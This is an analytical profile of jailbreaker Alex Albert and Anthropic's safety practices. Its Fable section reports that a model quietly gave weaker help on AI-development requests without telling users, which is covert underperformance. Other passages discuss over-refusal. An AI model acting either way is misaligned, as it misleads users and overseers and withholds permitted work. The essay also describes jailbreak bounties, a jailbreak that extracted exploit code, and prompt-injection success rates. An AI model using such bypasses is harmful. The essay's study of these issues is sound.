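Albert admitted that his optimism was a gut feeling and that his views on AI safety were still changing. This leaves a gap in his position, because if current methods were inadequate and models were improving quickly, someone had to make sure the necessary work was done in time. He relied on public attention and the companies themselves for this, although he had just criticised OpenAI for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty.

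Albert hoped AI would help with scientific discoveries and give everyone an excellent teacher, therapist or coach. He disagreed with predictions that AI would kill or enslave humanity, but he worried that a few people or an authoritarian government might use it to gain power. To prevent this, he proposed making the technology transparent and accessible to everyone.

### The Hollywood essay

Later that month, in *AI needs the Hollywood treatment*, Albert (2023) urged Hollywood and technology companies to make films that showed AI's benefits, such as scientists making breakthroughs with AI or robots taking over dangerous jobs. Snapchat had just given all its users My AI, a chatbot that appeared at the top of their chat list, and many had reacted with anger or fear. Albert blamed this reaction partly on decades of frightening films about AI.

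Albert's model was Disney's work for the US government in the Second World War. The day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, a naval official offered Walt Disney $90,000 for 20 training films, and by 1943 war work made up nearly 90% of the studio's output. Albert acknowledged that some of the films portrayed the enemy as inhuman, but he credited Disney with helping to create America's postwar enthusiasm for technology. His main figure, a tenfold rise in Disney's annual film output, does not measure whether the films changed anyone's mind.

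The essay fits awkwardly with his call for open scrutiny. Both came from a wish to involve people outside the AI world, and he complained in the essay that companies like OpenAI offered only vague promises about benefiting humanity. But in March he had wanted the public to question the companies' choices, and now he wanted those companies to help make films that would win the public over. He described the enemy as a version of ourselves "prone to rejecting further scientific progress". A real public debate has to leave room for people to reject some uses of AI, and for good reasons. Some Snapchat users, for example, objected to My AI because they were worried about their privacy, which a cheerful film would not have addressed.

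### His bet on bounties

OpenAI's bug bounty programme, announced in April 2023, paid people who found security flaws but not people who found jailbreaks. Albert was disappointed, because Brockman had raised the possibility of a bounty for red teamers a month earlier. Albert wrote that he would bet against OpenAI ever creating one, because the company was already getting the work for free, did not consider jailbreaks very important, and would face too many variations to reward them all. He suggested that OpenAI pay for any jailbreaks it later used to test GPT-5.

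He would have lost the bet. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a single prompt that got it to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made a later version of the scheme an ongoing programme and raised the top reward to $50,000. The company avoided paying for minor variations by requiring one prompt that defeated the whole test.

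Albert was right about ordinary jailbreaks, though. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March still excludes them. For example, the company will not reward jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

In 2024 Anthropic, which Albert had joined by then, also began offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar challenge the following year.

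These programmes let more people earn money for breaking models, but participants cannot publish their results as Albert did on Jailbreak Chat. OpenAI chooses the participants in its biology bounty and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in 2025 covered every prompt, answer and finding.

### Stronger models and the Fable dispute

Albert's warning about stronger models had its most public test in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted partners, and Anthropic said it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards. A serious jailbreak of Fable could therefore give an attacker far more help than GPT-4 had offered in 2023.

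Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

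Anthropic disputed the decision from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Kate Moussouris, an outside security specialist whose account Willison relayed, agreed with the company. Anthropic had shown her the White House's report on the jailbreak but was not paying her. She said that Fable had refused to review some code for security issues but had agreed to fix it, and that the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this normal defensive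 work that a developer could not block without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the filter also interferes with ordinary users' harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

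The episode bears out Albert's prediction that people would take jailbreaks more seriously as models improved. But the episode is poor evidence that jailbreaks had already become more harmful, because this one apparently gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft severity scale makes the same distinction using Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would get the lowest rating because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

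The other part of his warning, that developers would still have no completely reliable way to control stronger models, has held up well. Anthropic wrote that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It aims instead to make serious jailbreaks take a lot of effort to produce and to catch the ones that succeed. Outside and internal testers had, however, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic knew of none by the end of June.

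Prompt injection remains a problem too. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 operating a computer, 11% of attacks succeeded even with safeguards. Willison said that in application security even 99% protection would be a failing grade. In June 2026 he discussed research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that helps explain why these attacks persist. Developers use markers to separate their own instructions from a user's text, as OpenAI did with the message format it was promoting in 2023. Ye and his colleagues found that a passage's style influences models more than these markers do. When they changed the style of their test attacks without changing the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They expect defenders to keep playing "whack-a-mole" until models can reliably identify the source of a text.

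## His statements about Claude and prompting as an Anthropic employee

At Anthropic, Albert no longer had to guess how a company trained its models. By his second interview with The Cognitive Revolution, in 2024, he had helped large customers write prompts, worked on evaluating Claude and taken part in the launch of Claude 3. But he was also promoting a product, and he would not answer some questions. His descriptions of how Anthropic works are therefore more trustworthy than his praise for the results.

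Albert's account of how he started writing jailbreaks changed slightly after he joined Anthropic. In April 2023, before he worked there, he said he had started for fun after ChatGPT came out. Later, in Anthropic's *Behind the prompt*, a short video of prompting tips, he said he had started after reading Anthropic's August 2022 paper on red teaming. Both accounts can be true, since the paper came out three months before ChatGPT, but the later one gives Anthropic a bigger role.

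Some of his answers in 2024 revealed little. Labenz asked whether Anthropic avoided releasing models that pushed the state of the art forward, so as not to speed up the race between AI companies. Albert replied that Anthropic had never publicly said so, which doesn't settle whether it was doing so. He admitted this was "not a great answer" and referred listeners to a document on the company's website. He also declined to say how long Anthropic had tested Claude 3, but said testing went on throughout training.

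He marked a few opinions as his own. He said that "personally" he did not expect AI progress to stall. He also thought that research on alignment and on the inner workings of models was going well, but said these were not his fields and he was "speaking out of depth".

### Claude's character and possible experience

Labenz had noticed that Claude 3 Opus would discuss whether it had experiences, and did so well. He had expected a company to take the easier course of training its model to avoid the subject. Albert said that "we're just honest with Claude about the things we know" and the things Anthropic doesn't know. He said that Anthropic told Claude these questions had no perfect answer and did not push it towards either view, and that Claude's willingness to speculate seemed to result from this.

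"Telling" Claude something meant training it. When Labenz asked how this worked in practice, Albert said it was part of Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a model uses them to judge answers. He promised more detail in a post on Claude's character.

Anthropic published that post in June 2024. It listed traits the company wanted Claude to have, including some about being an AI, such as having no body and no memory of past conversations. According to a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, Claude generated all the data for this stage of training, but human researchers wrote the traits and closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour.

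One of the traits is hard to reconcile with Albert's account. In it, Claude describes itself as an AI that "can't develop deep or lasting feelings for humans". Anthropic sensibly wanted to keep users from misjudging their relationship with a chatbot, and the trait leaves open whether Claude experiences anything at all. But it rules out deep or lasting feelings for humans, and Anthropic had no obvious way to be certain of that.

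Labenz then asked what Albert himself believed. Some people Labenz knew were convinced that Claude was conscious, arguing that humans have long denied the moral status of others and that Claude's own reports are the only evidence available. Albert asked in reply how he could know that Labenz had experiences. He said Anthropic was starting to look into the matter, but he could not put a probability on Claude being conscious.

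Albert's comparison with Labenz does not justify refusing to give a probability. Nobody can prove that another person is conscious, yet almost everyone is nearly certain of it, because other people have similar brains and behave in similar ways. With Claude, the usual evidence is missing or unreliable. As Albert described, Anthropic had trained Claude on how to talk about this question, which makes its reports, including any denial, weak evidence.

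Albert also credited the character work with some of Opus's writing skill. He recalled that in his first full conversation with the model, its replies felt less robotic than those of earlier models. A year before, he had blamed RLHF for ChatGPT's robotic answers. But he said it was hard to tell how much any one ingredient of Opus's training had contributed, and compared training to putting a model in the oven and waiting to see what came out.

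By 2026 Anthropic had a much longer statement of what Claude should be like, a 20,000-word constitution on the model's values and character that Anthropic uses directly in training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Amanda Askell leads the work on the constitution.

Albert described his part in the process that May, in Behind the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026). Before training begins, his team chooses the main abilities the next model should have, such as coding or office work. It gets ideas from business customers and from Anthropic employees who run into problems in their own work. The host also reported that Anthropic employs full-time researchers to think about whether Claude is conscious, and that the company has no official position.

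According to jc-aiwiki's third-party notes on the interview, product managers use Claude to sort a large volume of user feedback into themes. They then create artificial examples of a problem users have complained about and turn these into an evaluation to measure whether a new model does better. One result is the continual adjustment of "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets Claude decide when a question needs longer reasoning.

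This system makes it possible to act on far more feedback than people could read. It also shares a weakness with Albert's jailbreak score, for which GPT-3.5 graded its own answers. If Claude has a blind spot, it may overlook complaints about that blind spot when it sorts the feedback.

The notes also quote Albert as saying that character matters more now because agents carry out long tasks on their own and have to make many judgement calls with nobody watching, so he considered what a model "cares about" very important. In 2024 he had discussed character mostly as a matter of tone and honesty in conversation.

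### Refusals and jailbreaks

At the end of the 2024 interview, Albert said that trying to jailbreak each new Claude was now part of his job at Anthropic. He said he still enjoyed it as a creative puzzle and did not think he would ever stop. He did not say how often he succeeded or what Anthropic changed in response.

Albert was more specific about how developers could protect their own applications. Labenz had found phone-calling apps that let him clone the voices of Donald Trump and Taylor Swift and call any number. Albert advised developers to stop putting every safety rule in the main prompt, where the model might miss some. He recommended first sending each request to a small, cheap model, such as Claude 3 Haiku, which would classify it by replying with a single letter. The application could then block the request or pass it to a larger model, adding a note to be careful if the request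 was borderline.

Albert added that developers could improve the first step by storing requests that people had sorted by hand. The application would look up the stored requests most similar to a new one and give them to the small model as examples. He said this had improved scores by a double-digit percentage in some cases, but did not describe the tests.

Labenz guessed that such a filter might be right more than 90% of the time, perhaps well over, and Albert agreed. Even a very accurate filter can cause many over-refusals, though, because most requests are harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and the filter is right 97% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests, it would catch 97 harmful requests and wrongly flag 2,997 harmless ones. Only about 3% of the flagged requests would be harmful. Blocking them all would annoy thousands of people, which is a good reason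 to use Albert's milder option of adding a note.

In April 2023 Albert had listed much the same design among several temporary fixes. In 2024 he called it the best and easiest strategy, and did not repeat his earlier warning about ways around filters. Labenz suggested addressing the delay Albert had complained about in 2023 by running both models at once and stopping the larger one if the filter raised an alarm.

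Albert appears to have said very little in public about whether Claude refuses too much, or about Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Willison's *13 posts tagged “alex-albert”*, which runs from April 2024 to May 2025, contains nothing by Albert on either subject. His Bluesky posts from December 2024 to February 2025 are mostly about new features and don't discuss either subject. He may have said more on X, where he made many of his announcements.

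The silence is noticeable because over-refusal remained an issue. In June 2026 Anthropic reported very low rates of it for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the areas covered by its main safety tests. But a writer for Android Authority reported that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused to continue a piece of creative writing, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. One anecdote does not disprove a low average rate, but a low rate would do little to reassure users who cannot predict which requests will be refused.

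Another dispute that month was closer to Albert's old complaint that AI companies set their models' rules in private. Anthropic had disclosed in a long technical document that Fable would detect requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison reported that, after a huge outcry, the company apologised and said it would hand such requests to an older model and tell users each time. The public explanations came from the company and its developer account. Albert, who by then worked on the research side, does not seem to have commented.

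### Complaints that Claude had got worse

In August 2024, Albert responded publicly to users who said that Claude's answers had got worse. He wrote that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues, and that Anthropic had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the system that runs it. He asked users to press the thumbs-down button to report anything they could reproduce, The Decoder reported. Pressing it also lets Anthropic see the conversation, as he had explained in his interview. His colleague Jason Clinton had responded to similar complaints that April by explaining that every server loaded the same unchanging model file (quoted in Willison, 2024).

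The request for reproducible cases was reasonable, because a run of bad answers may be chance and people may ask harder questions as they get used to a model. Still, Albert's denial was narrower than it may have sounded. One angry user quoted by The Decoder thought the fault lay in Claude's website, and a website can change a model's behaviour through different instructions or settings.

A change of this kind caused trouble in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in April that many developers and heavy users had found Claude more careless and more inclined to take shortcuts. Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" level, so the model processed less text per request. A spokesperson said the company had listed the change in its update log. Anthropic later traced the complaints to three changes in its products, including the coding tool Claude Code, and said its API was unaffected.

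Albert made a similar point the following month, telling Behind the Craft that the same model can respond differently in different products because each product adds its own prompt and tools. So customers can get worse answers even when a company truthfully says that it has not changed the model.

### Published system prompts

Albert had advised developers in April 2023 to treat system prompts as "public by default", just after his My AI experiment showed how easily they leaked. He thought developers should focus on limiting the damage rather than preventing leaks, for example by splitting a task into smaller parts.

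On 26 August 2024 he announced on X that Anthropic would publish the default system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and log any changes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* noted that he gave no reason. At least part of the reason was probably that users wanted to know when Anthropic changed something. He acknowledged this at the start of his reply to the complaints about Claude's quality, and Willison dated that reply to the same day.

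Anthropic had already been fairly open about these instructions. Askell explained Claude's system prompt in detail in March 2024, and in April Albert explained a new line that stopped Claude from responding as if it could open web links.

The first release covered three models, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, highlighted instructions for Sonnet to behave as if it could not recognise faces and to avoid beginning an answer with "Certainly". All three prompts were dated 12 July, which gave some support to Albert's claim that nothing had changed in August. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic still had not released the models themselves or their training data.

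The log has proved useful because outsiders can compare versions of the prompt. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found a long new section on lyrics in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. The section had appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

Anthropic still publishes Claude's system prompts, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes one dated 9 November. Willison (2026) wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that no other major AI company was publishing its chatbots' prompts in April 2026. But he regretted that Anthropic left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which he considered arguably more important. The published prompts also don't cover Claude Code or Claude Cowork, an agent for office work.

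Anthropic's *System prompts* now states that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. This is less than most readers would have expected from Albert's promise to log changes to the "default system prompts".

Publishing Claude's system prompts addresses only part of Albert's 2023 complaint about hidden values. The prompts show the instructions Anthropic adds after training, but much of Claude's behaviour comes from the training itself. The public can learn more about that behaviour from Claude's constitution. Albert had more or less told other developers to give up on keeping their prompts secret, but Anthropic has not. In July, an index of its documentation by Tech Dev Notes (2026) still listed advice on reducing prompt leaks.

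### From prompting tips to official guidance

Albert's newsletter tips were often tricks he had come across that week. In *Report 7*, for instance, he recommended asking a model to find the problems in its own answer and then improve the answer. At Anthropic he turned such tips into a more general method. His video gave five pieces of advice: describe the task clearly, mark the parts of the prompt, give examples, use the model's capacity for long texts, and let it reason before it answers. He recommended marking the parts with XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets, because Anthropic had trained Claude to pay attention to them.

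The video's example was a prompt for removing personal details from a text. A hasty user might write:

> Remove the personal information from this message: Sam Ortiz is bringing the folding chairs. His number is 555-0178.

This does not say whether a name counts as personal information, or what should replace it. A version that follows most of Albert's advice might look like this:

```
Replace every name, email address and phone number in the
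text below with XXX. Leave everything else unchanged.

<example>
Original: Call Priya on 555-0142 about the picnic.
Edited: Call XXX on XXX about the picnic.
</example>

<text>
Sam Ortiz is bringing the folding chairs. His number is 555-0178.
</text>

First list the personal details you find. Then give the edited text.
```

Albert said that Anthropic ran every new prompt against a set of benchmarks to find out whether it worked better. The longer prompt here looks better, and a developer could test both prompts on 50 messages containing, say, 120 personal details. If the first prompt removed 102 of them and the second removed 117, the success rate would have risen from 85% to 97.5%. The developer would also have to count the words that each prompt removed by mistake, since a prompt that deleted everything would have a success rate of 100%.

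Of the five tips, Albert came to value examples most. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would paste in five of his own programming guides and have Opus write a new one in the same style. In August 2024 he called examples his "#1" recommendation and said that prompt caching, a new Anthropic feature, removed their main drawback. Developers had been paying to process the same examples with every request, and caching let them reuse the processed examples. He also suggested having a large model write examples for a smaller one.

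Albert was advertising a feature here, and his claim that the extra cost was "basically zero" holds only if a developer reuses the same examples often. He also did not mention a risk in his suggestion about smaller models. Models readily imitate examples, as he had said himself, so a small model may also copy the large one's mistakes.

In July 2024 Albert wrote that Anthropic had found it very hard to improve Claude's reading of images through text instructions. Better prompts could help Claude reason about what it had already seen in an image, but did little to help it pick up more.

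Much of this remains in Anthropic's current guidance. In the Opus 5 system prompt, published in its documentation, Anthropic tells Claude to recommend clear instructions, examples, step-by-step reasoning and XML tags when users ask for help with prompting. It also still teaches developers to define success and build evaluations before judging a prompt.

Prompts now often need less detail. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's advice that prompts for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable, and that developers should consider removing old instructions if the model does better without them. In May 2026 Albert likewise advised companies to build as little as possible around a model. Adaptive thinking has also made his fifth tip partly unnecessary, because the model now determines when to reason at length.

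He had expected something like this in 2024, when he recommended having Haiku read 100 documents and pass the relevant parts to Opus, but thought such intermediate steps would soon be unnecessary. His own prompts were already becoming looser. That October he shared one asking Claude to find an interesting public dataset, build a program to classify it and present the results, and telling it not to get discouraged if things went badly at first.

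### Tools and evaluations

Much of Albert's developer work concerned ways of connecting Claude to other software. One was tool use, which had been the most requested feature among Anthropic's developers. He explained that the model chooses a tool, such as a weather service, and supplies the details, such as the name of a city. The developer's own program then runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. He acknowledged that OpenAI's version worked the same way, with minor differences.

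In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to data and tools. For example, a company can write one MCP server for its database, and any compatible AI application can use it. The first version worked only with programs on the user's computer. In January 2025 Albert publicised a development plan that included remote connections, controls on who could use them and better support for agents.

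Such connections carry the prompt injection risk he raised in 2023. Access controls do not remove it, because a trusted service can still deliver a web page or email written by someone else. His summary of the plan did not mention this risk.

Albert also wanted outsiders to build better evaluations. He thought ordinary users were becoming less able to judge models, and said he often could not tell whether an answer to an advanced physics question was right. This limited the value of popular rankings in which people vote for the better of two answers. The rankings also missed common business uses, such as answering questions from a company's own documents.

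In 2024, Albert asked for three kinds of test. He wanted tests of long tasks with many steps, such as preparing a change to a software project. He also wanted tests of whether a model could draw insights from 200,000 tokens of text, since he thought the needle-in-a-haystack test had served its purpose. Finally, he wanted many more expert-level exams like GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, for a wide range of professions. All three would measure how capable a model is. He did not ask for better outside tests of jailbreaks or refusals, although he had made his name by breaking chatbots.
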